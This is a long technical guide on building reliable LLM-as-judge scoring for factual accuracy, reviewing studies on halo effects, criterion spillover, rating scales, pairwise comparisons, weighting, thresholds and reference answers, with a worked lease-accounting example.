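*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examines criterion scores using the same benchmark, Arena-Hard Auto, and the same five criteria as *Style Outweighs Substance*. The judges were GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two open-weight models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. In a single reply, the judge compared two answers on each criterion and then gave an overall verdict. Each verdict had five levels, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which the researchers converted to scores from 1 to 5.

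For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation between the scores was above 0.93. The five scores therefore carried almost the same information.

The researchers then checked whether the overall verdicts followed from the judges' own criterion scores. Like Cao and colleagues, they fitted a formula with a weight for each criterion, a method called regression:

> Predicted overall score = b + w₁ × correctness + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × safety + w₄ × conciseness + w₅ × style

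The computer chooses b and the five weights to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual overall scores. Suppose five overall scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the formula predicts 1, 3, 3, 3 and 5. (A real fit uses far more comparisons.) Two predictions are off by one, so the squared errors add up to 2. Ignoring the criteria and guessing the average of 3 every time would give squared errors of 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. The criteria therefore leave 2/10, or 20%, of the variation in overall scores unexplained.

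The researchers also tried a more flexible formula, in which the effect of one criterion can depend on another, and based their figures on whichever formula fitted better:

| Judge | Variation in overall verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
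| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These shares would be close to zero if the overall verdict only summarised the five criteria. DeepSeek, at the bottom of the table, gave overall verdicts that were only weakly related to its own scores.

However, the figures probably overstate the problem. The judge's instructions were to weight each criterion according to the task. A judge that put correctness first for a coding question and style first for a short story would be following those instructions, but a formula with one fixed set of weights would fit its verdicts badly. DeepSeek also had trouble with the output format. When it ran without reasoning, 13% to 21% of its scores were unreadable, depending on the setting, and the researchers' software recorded these as "no preference". Less than 0.1% of GPT-4o mini's scores were unreadable, so its 26% is easier to interpret.

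A developer who looked only at the leaderboard would not notice any of this. After Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into one rating per model, the same kind of formula explained at least 99.8% of the variation in those ratings, though a formula with five weights can fit a dozen or so models quite easily.

Some of the overlap between criteria came from the prompt's definition of correctness, which covers typos and failure to follow style and formatting instructions as well as factual errors. The definition also includes the sentence "Short answers typically score higher on correctness." Even a judge that followed this definition perfectly could lower the correctness score for a misspelt word, so the score could not measure accuracy alone.

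### Why correlated scores don't prove a halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in human ratings, in which a good or bad impression of one quality affects the ratings of others. Correlations above 0.93 may reflect this effect, but they can also arise because good answers tend to be good in several ways. The models in one of the benchmark's comparison groups ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 whose answers are likely to be wrong, incomplete and badly written. Even a judge with no halo effect would give such models scores that rise and fall together across criteria.

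To find a halo effect, researchers must separate it from these real differences in quality. Sunkavalli (2026) attempted this with student essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixing the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting the data. Twelve models each scored 977 Brazilian essays three times on the five competencies of the national secondary-school exam, ENEM. The competencies concern writing and argument, so the study tests for halo effects in general, not for mistakes about specialist facts.

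The analysis uses a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It predicts how likely a judge is to give the higher of two neighbouring scores:

> Log-odds of the higher score = quality of the essay − severity of the judge − difficulty of the competency − effect of the repetition − difficulty of that step on the scale

The residual is the score a judge gives minus the predicted score. If the model predicts 120 points on one competency and the judge gives 160, the residual is 40. If the same judge also scores the essay's other competencies above the predictions, a general impression may have raised all the scores. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different competencies.

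Before this adjustment, the correlations between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across the judges, with the human scores in the middle at 0.64. After the adjustment, the judges' correlations averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Much of the raw correlation therefore reflected real differences between the essays, but some halo effect remained, and its size varied considerably between judges.

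It is less clear whether that is more than trained raters show. For comparison, Sunkavalli used two sets of English essays, each with scores from two trained raters. The raters' residual halo was close to zero on one set and 0.26 on the other, with a pooled value of 0.148. The judges exceeded the pooled value by slightly more than the planned margin of 0.10, but they had scored different essays, in another language and with another rubric.

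Sunkavalli then had the judges score the two English sets as well, and calculated halo for people and models together:

| Essay set | Median judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge had more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Adding the judges' scores to the Rasch model in the second analysis sharply raised the human figures, although the raters and essays were the same, so figures from different studies are hard to compare. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that judges show more halo than trained raters, but regards the question as unresolved until someone repeats the matched comparison with a plan fixed in advance. If an expert's accuracy scores also depend on how well an answer reads, a developer who matches a judge to that expert still won't have a measure of accuracy alone.

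### A contradiction lowers the fluency score

Changing one quality of a text gives clearer evidence, because the other qualities should stay the same. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, did this with 1,000 short texts, such as summaries and paraphrases. They used GPT-4 to make 18 kinds of edit, each designed to damage one quality. Forty annotators checked a sample to confirm which criteria each edit should affect. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and edited texts on 11 criteria, one at a time. The table shows how far the average score fell for four of the edits.

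| Edit | Fluency | Grammar | No contradictions | Nothing made up | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that contradict the source | 2.80 | 2.78 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 2.52 |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 3.65 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Details missing from the source | 0.27 | 0.41 | 1.18 | 2.17 | 0.23 |
| A deleted sentence | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

In the first row's example, the source conversation favours tablet brands other than Apple, but the edited summary calls Apple the best brand. The new sentence is grammatical, yet edits of this kind lowered the grammar score by 2.78 points. GPT-3.5 seems to have lowered every score because of the contradiction.

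Spelling mistakes had the opposite effect. They took 1.22 points off the score for avoiding contradictions, although misspelling a word doesn't change what a summary claims. With such a judge, a correct answer from a doctor who types carelessly could lose marks for accuracy. The last row shows a different weakness, since deleting a whole sentence made almost no difference to the informativeness score.

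GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at keeping the others unchanged. A more capable judge may therefore catch more errors without separating the criteria any better. Hu and colleagues also told the judges to rely only on the given criterion, which brought slight and unstable improvements. It sometimes helped to have the judge list the relevant problems first, or check afterwards whether it had kept to the criterion, but no method worked well in every case. When the researchers left the criterion blank, contradictions and bad grammar still lowered the scores, which suggests that models penalise these faults by default.

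These are older models, and they were given the source text, which makes a contradiction easy to spot. A judge given only a specialist question and an answer has to check the facts against what it learned in training.

### What a detailed definition adds

A developer might hope to solve the problem by defining accuracy more precisely. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested how much definitions help, using 34 criteria from eight datasets with human scores. The simplest prompt asked for the quality of a response, from 1 to 5. The second version named a criterion, such as "Logicality", without explaining it. The third added a definition and, where available, a description of every score. These are the average correlations with the human scores:

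| Judge | Quality only | Named criterion | Full definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |

Naming the criterion helped GPT-4 Turbo, but defining it added almost nothing. Phi-3 did worse with the definition than without it. Hu and colleagues similarly found that GPT-3.5 reacted to their edits in nearly the same way across five kinds of criterion description. It seemed to rely on the meaning it had already learned for a word like "fluency".

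Definitions mattered more when the usual meaning of the word was a poor guide to the criterion. For harmlessness, the average correlation rose from 0.749 with the name alone to 0.928 with the full definition. "Accuracy" may be a similar case, because some people would call an answer inaccurate if it leaves out an exception, while others would call it incomplete. Even researchers who use the same data can define a criterion differently. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that tested judges against one set of human fluency ratings. One paper wrote its own definition, another gave none, and the third kept the original but labelled the lowest score "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder.

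Defining a criterion can't give a judge knowledge it lacks. On logical correctness, a criterion used for maths and coding solutions among others, GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.68 with human scores, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B and 0.33 for Phi-3. Only GPT-4 gave wrong solutions low scores, while the other models mostly rated them as very good. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that a judge needs to be able to solve a task itself before it can grade the solution. A weak judge that gives a wrong lease limit full marks for accuracy may therefore understand the criterion but not know the correct limit.

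*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found a related difference between criteria in safety judgments. Six judges answered yes/no questions about answers to requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for help with automated decisions, and then about translations of the same answers into five languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash was quite consistent about whether an answer contained warnings, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.83, but its alpha was only 0.46 for whether the answer was safe. A judge can find a warning by reading the text, but judging safety requires more interpretation. Accuracy is also hard to judge from the text alone, since a wrong limit looks just like a right one.

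### One prompt for all criteria or one for each

When an LLM judge scores several criteria in one reply, each score becomes part of the text from which it produces the next. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 score news summaries on coherence, consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency and relevance in a single reply. The correlation between coherence and consistency scores was 0.979 for GPT-4 but only 0.315 for human experts. Both graded the same kind of summaries, so differences in quality can't easily explain the gap.

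The order of the criteria mattered slightly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.400 when it scored coherence first and 0.368 when it scored coherence fourth. A developer who has to use a single prompt should probably put accuracy first.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call reduces the spillover. In an exploratory part of the study, Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges rescore 125 essays, with one call for each competency. The median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about research papers, also found that separate scoring stops one odd score from affecting the rest.

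Reducing the halo effect doesn't necessarily make scores more accurate, however. Feuer and colleagues found that scoring criteria separately on Arena-Hard changed the scores dramatically but left the ranking of models largely the same. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with human labels. The study used three recent, inexpensive judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each graded nine sets of texts, including chemistry answers, health advice and essays by language learners. In one run the judge received a single criterion per call, and in the other it received the whole rubric and gave a verdict on every criterion.

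Of the 27 comparisons, only four showed a clear difference in how often the judge matched the human label:

| Texts | Judge | One criterion per call | Whole rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays | GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| Learner essays | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.8% | 35.9% |
| Assistant replies | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.6% | 50.1% |
| Answers to forum questions | GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.6% | 66.3% |

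The whole rubric worked better for essays, and separate calls worked better for the two kinds of answers to users' questions. The essay results are firmer, since only they stayed significant in the main test after the researchers corrected for 27 comparisons. On the chemistry answers and health advice, which are closest to specialist question answering, the two methods differed by at most 2.2 points.

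Luna's verdicts differed between the whole-rubric run and the run with separate calls on 24.3% of the criteria. Some of this was chance, because repeating the whole-rubric run on a tenth of the texts changed 13.8% of the verdicts there. The changes between the two methods went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Separate calls therefore seem to make scores more independent but not reliably more correct.

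Scoring accuracy in a separate call is still a sensible default, because the score can't be anchored to a style score earlier in the same reply and the call is easier to test on its own. Rao and Callison-Burch note that the cost rises far less than the number of calls. But a separate call does not guarantee that other qualities of the answer won't affect the accuracy score. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, spelling mistakes lowered the score for avoiding contradictions even though the judge scored each criterion separately.

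### Setting up and checking an accuracy score

The first step is to write a definition that says what to ignore as well as what to check. For the lease question, the prompt might look like this:

> Here is a question about lease accounting, with an answer. Score only whether the factual statements in the answer are correct. A wrong figure, date, rule or condition is an error, even if the rest of the answer is right. Ignore length, formatting, tone, spelling and grammar unless they change what the answer claims. Do not lower the score for missing information unless the omission makes a statement false or misleading.

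Grammar has an exception because a missing "not" can reverse a rule. The exception for omissions covers answers that present a rule as universal when it has important exceptions. Other omissions belong under completeness, which needs its own prompt.

The second step is to run this prompt in its own call, without asking for any other scores. Another call can score the language alone, using a similar prompt that tells the judge to ignore whether the statements are true.

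The third step is to test both prompts on an answer that an accountant has confirmed as correct. The developer makes two altered copies. In one, "12 months or less" becomes "24 months or less" and everything else stays the same. The other keeps every fact but contains several spelling mistakes. If the prompts work, the scores should change like this:

| Version | Accuracy score | Language score |
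|---|---|---|
| Limit changed to 24 months | Falls | Stays the same |
| Spelling mistakes added | Stays the same | Falls |

One answer is too few, because scores also vary by chance. The developer should repeat the test on a range of answers and score the unaltered versions more than once to measure that variation. A full test needs more kinds of error and more careful controls.

Checking only that harmless edits don't change the score would be misleading, since a judge that gave every answer a 4 would pass. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge must also change its verdict when a small edit changes the quality it is meant to measure. When they tested judges on overclaiming, the judges scored 0.945 for stability under harmless edits but only 0.319 for responsiveness to edits that mattered. The judges tended to detect when a claim was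 extended to more situations, but largely missed it when a claim became more certain. In medicine, changing "may reduce the risk" to "reduces the risk" would make a claim more certain in this way, so it is worth adding a similar edit to the test.

The pattern of failures helps to show what is wrong. If the planted error lowers both scores, the judge has probably detected it but is mixing the criteria, and the accuracy score may be usable even though the language score is not. If spelling mistakes lower the accuracy score, correct answers in poor English will look less accurate than they are. If the 24-month limit doesn't affect the accuracy score at all, the judge may not have learned the rule, and rewording the definition is unlikely to help.

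## Choosing the scale and the rule for combining scores

A developer with a working accuracy prompt still has to decide what form the grade takes (a yes or no, a label, a number or a choice between two answers) and how much weight accuracy gets relative to qualities such as helpfulness and detail. Either decision can put a wrong answer ahead of a correct one, even when the judge noticed the error.

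| Format | What it reveals about correctness | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict | Whether the answer passes | How serious the error is |
| Correct, incorrect or not attempted | Whether a model guesses or admits it doesn't know | How serious the error is |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | Rough degrees of accuracy | Which score is the lowest acceptable one |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | Finer degrees, if the judge can tell them apart | Whether a one-point gap is more than chance |
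| Pairwise comparison | Which answer is more accurate | Whether either answer is correct |

### Yes/no verdicts and three-way labels

A yes/no verdict works best when the question has one right answer and the judge can see it. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten recent models on 600 very hard questions, each with a candidate answer and the verified correct answer. Across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, an average of 96.5% of verdicts were right. This figure may be slightly too high, because the "right" verdict was usually the one that at least 90% of the combinations had given.

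The judges were similarly accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of their errors were wrong answers marked correct, compared with 52.4% with a long prompt containing detailed instructions and examples.

A judge that gives a yes/no verdict also sets the threshold for passing. *RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) used GPT-4o to compare rewritten eligibility rules for clinical trials with the official revisions. On a scale from 0 to 4, GPT-4o rated 75.3% of one model's texts at least 3 (largely equivalent) and 25.0% at 4 (fully equivalent). When asked directly whether the same texts were acceptable, it accepted only 20%. Its yes/no threshold was therefore close to full equivalence, which a reader could not have inferred from the word "acceptable".

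The study also had ten experts rate some of the texts. GPT-4o's kappa with them was 0.694 on the 0 to 4 scale but only 0.292 for yes/no verdicts. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements by the square of their size. A 3 against a 4 counts a sixteenth as much as a 0 against a 4, while every yes/no disagreement counts in full. Yes/no verdicts can do better on narrower questions. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark based on Brazilian university entrance exams, a judge decided whether answers met individual marking points. Its kappa was 0.69 with one human grader and 0.64 with another, compared with 0.82 between the two graders. When the judge erred, it was usually too lenient.

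A third label, "not attempted", lets the judge distinguish wrong answers from questions the model declined to answer. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 tax questions correctly. One gets the other 40 wrong, while the other gets 10 wrong and recommends an accountant for the remaining 30. Yes/no grading gives both models 60%, although the first is much more dangerous to rely on. The prompt has to define the label carefully, because an answer such as "probably 12 months, but possibly 24" could fit any of the three. None of the scale comparisons below includes this format, so the argument for it is based on this reasoning rather than on measured agreement with experts.

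### Does the range of numbers matter?

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the same twelve graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They compared the average human score with the average model score using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores are identical and falls if one side consistently gives higher scores.

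| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six benchmarks | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but this is weak evidence for using it everywhere. The 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench, and 0–100 did best on STS-B. The average gap between the human and model scores hardly changed across the three scales, at 11.1%, 12.2% and 11.5% of the range. The result also doesn't show that fewer levels are better, because raters could use fractions and give 3.5 out of 5 instead of 7 out of 10. The students may have caused part of the dip at 0–10, since their agreement with one another fell slightly on that scale while the models' agreement rose.

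Agreement depended much more on the type of question than on the range of the scale. On TruthfulQA, the closest of these benchmarks to a test of factual accuracy, agreement was modest on every scale. Li and colleagues found that the largest disagreements typically depended on a few specific details, such as a single factual claim that the model had missed, and changing the range can't supply a missing fact.

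Vaugrante and Hagendorff tried four ranges on sentences that people had rated for sentiment and toxicity. Here the judges' scores were closer to the human average on the finer scales. After conversion to a seven-point scale, the average gap was 0.08 points with 0–1 and 0–100, and 0.15 points with 1–7 and −3 to 3. Much of the difference came from toxicity ratings on the −3 to 3 scale, probably because judges read 0 as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. Switching among the other three ranges changed the toxicity scores by only 0.07 points on average. A developer should therefore avoid a scale with zero in the middle, but has little reason to expect much from switching among the others.

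Some developers choose a scale by checking how often several judges give the same score. For *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on chatbots' memories of users, three judges gave identical scores to 40% of 30 samples on a five-point scale and 13.3% on a ten-point one. But judges with fewer scores to choose from match more often by chance.

### Ratings that vary and bunch near the top

Without a reference answer, LLM judges tend to give most answers high scores, and their scores can change when they rate the same answer again. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), twelve open-weight judges rated answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common score for an answer only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time. Two of the judges gave average scores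 between 7 and 8 out of 10 to answers that GPT-4 had rejected in favour of a better one.

Bunched scores produce ties. The table shows how often two of the judges scored the answer GPT-4 preferred higher than the one it rejected. The last two columns are calculated from the study's published agreement rates with and without ties.

| Judge | Scale | Same order as GPT-4 | Tie | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
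| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

For the Llama judge, most of the ties that disappeared on the longer scale became verdicts that matched GPT-4's. InternLM's ties fell by about half, but its matching and opposite verdicts rose almost equally, by 17.4 and 17.8 points. GPT-4's preferences don't measure correctness, but a developer can run the same check on pairs where an expert has marked one answer wrong.

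Girrbach and colleagues recommend averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each before it writes one. If a judge gives a 60% probability to 4 and 40% to 5, the score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4. This breaks many ties and removes the randomness of picking one number. The method raised average accuracy on pairwise benchmarks by up to five percentage points over ordinary 1 to 10 ratings. But the developer needs access to the probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide, and a judge that is confident in a false statement will still give it a high score.

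### When ratings and pairwise choices conflict

The same judge can rate answer A above answer B and then choose B when it compares them directly. *TrustJudge* measured how often this happens, using answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge and a five-point scale, ratings and pairwise choices conflicted for 23.32% of pairs. This figure includes pairs with equal ratings where the judge picked a winner, so some of the conflicts reflect a coarse scale rather than a reversed preference. A finer scale combined with probability weighting reduced the rate to 14.89%.

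Pairwise choices can also conflict. A judge may prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. It may also rate A equal to B and B equal to C, but still prefer A to C. *TrustJudge* found such contradictions in 15.22% of the groups of answers it checked with the same judge. A leaderboard built from these choices would depend partly on which pairs the developer compared.

When two answers are almost equally good, a forced choice can suggest a difference that isn't there. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran the same 29 comparisons 50 times each with two small OpenAI models. The pairs were deliberately close, and the average ratings of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on each comparison went against the majority. Part of this instability may be position bias, because the order of the answers varied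 between runs. For this set, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50.

Small differences in tone can decide a close comparison too. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, and told it not to change the facts. The rewritten answer won about 35% of the time in pairwise comparison, but only 9% of the time when the judge rated each answer separately from 1 to 7.

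Separate ratings could seem stable only because they barely respond to anything, so the researchers also used answers that broke one or more formatting instructions. At first, both separate ratings and pairwise comparisons usually ranked the worse answer lower. When the worse answer was made more assertive, pairwise accuracy dropped sharply, while the accuracy of separate ratings stayed about the same. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, separate ratings tied 85% to 93% of the time, and pairwise comparisons tied 2% to 7% of the time. A tie was the right result for these pairs, but ties were a weakness in Girrbach and colleagues' test, where GPT-4 had preferred one answer. The formatting test didn't cover medical or legal facts, but a confident tone could plausibly sway a comparison of two answers about a lease in the same way.

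Pairwise verdicts also discard the size of the difference between scores. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, point out that a win by 8 to 2 counts the same as a win by 9 to 8. Across eight judges, Elo ratings based on wins, losses and ties differed by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 points from ratings derived from human preferences, which don't measure correctness. Converting the score differences into win probabilities reduced the error to 17.9 points in their headline result.

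### What each score is supposed to mean

A number is only as useful as the description attached to it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, publish a full set of descriptions for scoring accuracy from 0 to 10. These are the upper levels:

| Score | Description of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9.0–10.0 | Completely accurate, no errors |
| 8.0–8.9 | Generally accurate, very few minor errors |
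| 7.0–7.9 | Mostly accurate, some errors |
| 6.0–6.9 | Average accuracy, some obvious errors |
| 5.0–5.9 | Poor accuracy, multiple errors |

On this scale, an answer with some obvious errors gets more than half marks. The descriptions are mainly about the number and visibility of errors, and barely about what those errors would lead a reader to do. A long answer about a drug could get only the dose wrong and still be mostly accurate, so a judge could reasonably give it a 7. A subtle error may also be more dangerous than an obvious one, because the reader is less likely to notice it.

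The prompt then averages accuracy with relevance, depth, logic and clarity. If an answer with some obvious errors gets 6.5 for accuracy and 9 for everything else, its overall score is (6.5 + 4 × 9) / 5 = 8.5, which counts as good quality work on the prompt's scale. The prompt also includes an instruction that most answers should score between 6.0 and 8.9, which encourages some bunching in that range. Yang and colleagues used the scores to find answers of similar overall quality, so this matters less for them, but it would matter a great deal if another developer used the same prompt to approve medical answers.

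For specialist questions, it makes more sense to describe each level by its consequences:

> 3: Every factual statement is correct.
> 2: There is an error, but it would not change what the reader should do.
> 1: An error would change what the reader should do.
> 0: The main answer is wrong.

With these levels, an answer that gives the 24-month lease limit scores 0, no matter how much correct background it includes. Telling a 2 from a 1 requires some specialist knowledge, so an expert should give the judge examples of both.

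A judge may not follow even clear descriptions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, kept the descriptions but reversed the numbers, so that "excellent" became 1 instead of 5. They then converted the reversed scores back and compared them with the originals. They also ran the original prompt twice, because judges sometimes change their scores even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. On news summaries, GPT-4o mini repeated its score 90.1% of the time with the same prompt but matched it only 65.2% of the time with reversed numbers. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. Agreement fell by more than two percentage points in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark.

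Six of the seven judges were least affected when they scored whether a summary's facts matched the source article. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a judge relies less on the numbers when it has something to check the text against. Averaging the scores from both versions of the prompt brought the results closer to the benchmark labels in 17 of 21 cases where the labels named a better answer. Using both prompts doubles the cost, and some of the gain may come simply from averaging two runs.

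### Weighted averages and minimum thresholds

Take the two lease answers from the earlier example again, the brief one with the correct limit and the detailed one with the wrong limit. Suppose a judge now scores them from 1 to 10 like this:

| | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Relevance | Detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and correct | 9 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6.75 |
| Detailed and wrong | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 7.50 |

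With equal weights, the wrong answer again gets the higher score. Equal weighting is common. Kargi and Salinas, for example, average six criteria, including factuality. Losing six points on factuality therefore lowers the average by one point, and an answer can make up for it by scoring 1.2 points higher on each of the other five criteria.

The developer can give accuracy more weight. On the other three criteria, the brief answer averages 6 and the detailed one about 8.67. If accuracy has weight a and the other three share the rest equally, the brief answer wins when:

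> 9a + 6(1 − a) > 4a + 8.67(1 − a)

This simplifies to 5a > 2.67(1 − a), so accuracy needs more than about 35% of the weight. At 50%, the brief answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.33. The developer should calculate the weighted score in code, because a judge asked for an overall score may apply different weights.

However, no fixed weight works for every pair. If the judge follows the published descriptions above and gives the wrong answer a 7 for accuracy because most of it is accurate, the accuracy gap shrinks from five points to two and the required weight rises to about 57%. If the judge misses the error and gives both answers a 9 for accuracy, no weight can put the correct answer ahead.

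With a minimum threshold, the developer fails any answer that scores below, say, 7 for accuracy, and compares only the remaining answers on helpfulness, relevance and detail. The detailed answer fails because it scored 4 for accuracy. This rule suits questions where one wrong fact makes the whole answer unsafe. The cut-off has to match the scale's description of each score. On Yang and colleagues' scale, for example, a cut-off of 6 would admit answers with "some obvious errors".

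The drawback is that a small change in the accuracy score can now decide everything. If accuracy has half the weight in an average, a one-point scoring error moves the total by half a point. With a threshold, the same error can turn a pass into a fail. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) offers a way to think about this. It treats a rating as a noisy impression of quality, which the judge sorts into scores using a series of cut points. The chance that an answer reaches a given cut-off is then:

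> Probability of passing = σ((quality − cut-off) / noise)

As before, σ turns a number into a probability, and an answer exactly at the cut-off has a 50% chance of passing. In the invented example below, the noise is 1 point, and "quality" means how accurate the answer typically looks to the judge.

| Answer | Quality as the judge sees it | Passes with cut-off 7 | Passes with cut-off 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
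| Correct | 9 | 88% | 73% |
| Wrong, error noticed | 4 | 5% | 2% |
| Wrong, error missed | 9 | 88% | 73% |

If a judge scores 60 correct and 40 wrong answers and detects the error in half of the wrong ones, a cut-off of 7 rejects about 7 correct answers and accepts about 19 wrong ones. The false rejection rate is 12% and the false acceptance rate is 46%. Raising the cut-off to 8 changes these rates to 27% and 37%, which means rejecting nine more correct answers and about four more wrong ones. The judge missed the error in almost all the wrong answers that still pass.

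Before setting a threshold, a developer should therefore measure both rates on answers that experts have marked. Scoring borderline answers several times and averaging the scores reduces random error, and a specialist can review the answers that remain close to the cut-off. Neither step helps much with errors the judge misses, because it will usually score those answers well above the cut-off, so the specialist won't see them.

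## What the judge must see to recognise a wrong answer

To determine whether the lease limit is 12 or 24 months, the judge has to rely on its training or on something else in the prompt, because a clearer definition of accuracy doesn't give the limit.

Sometimes training can't help a judge. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The answering system retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that read only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, but the same judge flagged the reply once it could read the passages. With different passages, the same reply would have been correct. A judge that sees only the reply cannot tell the two cases apart, so any fixed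 verdict will be wrong in one of them.

Extra instructions can even distract a judge from the facts. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) compared ways of grading answers about audio recordings. When the researchers told the judge not to reward verbose answers, its agreement with hand grading on 93 answers fell from 92% to 89%. They report that the judge had started to treat length as evidence of correctness instead of checking the fact. The drop is about three answers and may be due to chance, but the result gives little reason to expect that rewording the instructions will help much.

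### Questions the judge can and cannot answer itself

Krumdick and colleagues measured how much a judge depends on knowing the answer. Their finance benchmark, BFF-Bench, has 160 questions in 80 two-part conversations. One follow-up question, for example, asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts for the first nine months. The professionals' answer shows each step of the calculation and arrives at an expense of $7,875. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and had six models answer all 200 questions, which produced 1,200 answers.

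Three people marked each answer as correct, incorrect or "not sure". The professionals who wrote the finance questions also graded the answers to them. They could consult outside material but not chatbots, and they marked an answer incorrect if any part of it was wrong. The researchers published these judgments as a dataset called VERDICTS. Their own experiments excluded the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no consensus or mostly chose "not sure".

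Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each judge graded every answer with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with a human-written reference. Each verdict was the majority of five runs. The experts had also graded the judges' own answers, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge answered correctly from those it got wrong. The table shows the judges' agreement with the experts in single-answer rating, measured by Cohen's kappa.

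| Judge | Judge's own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
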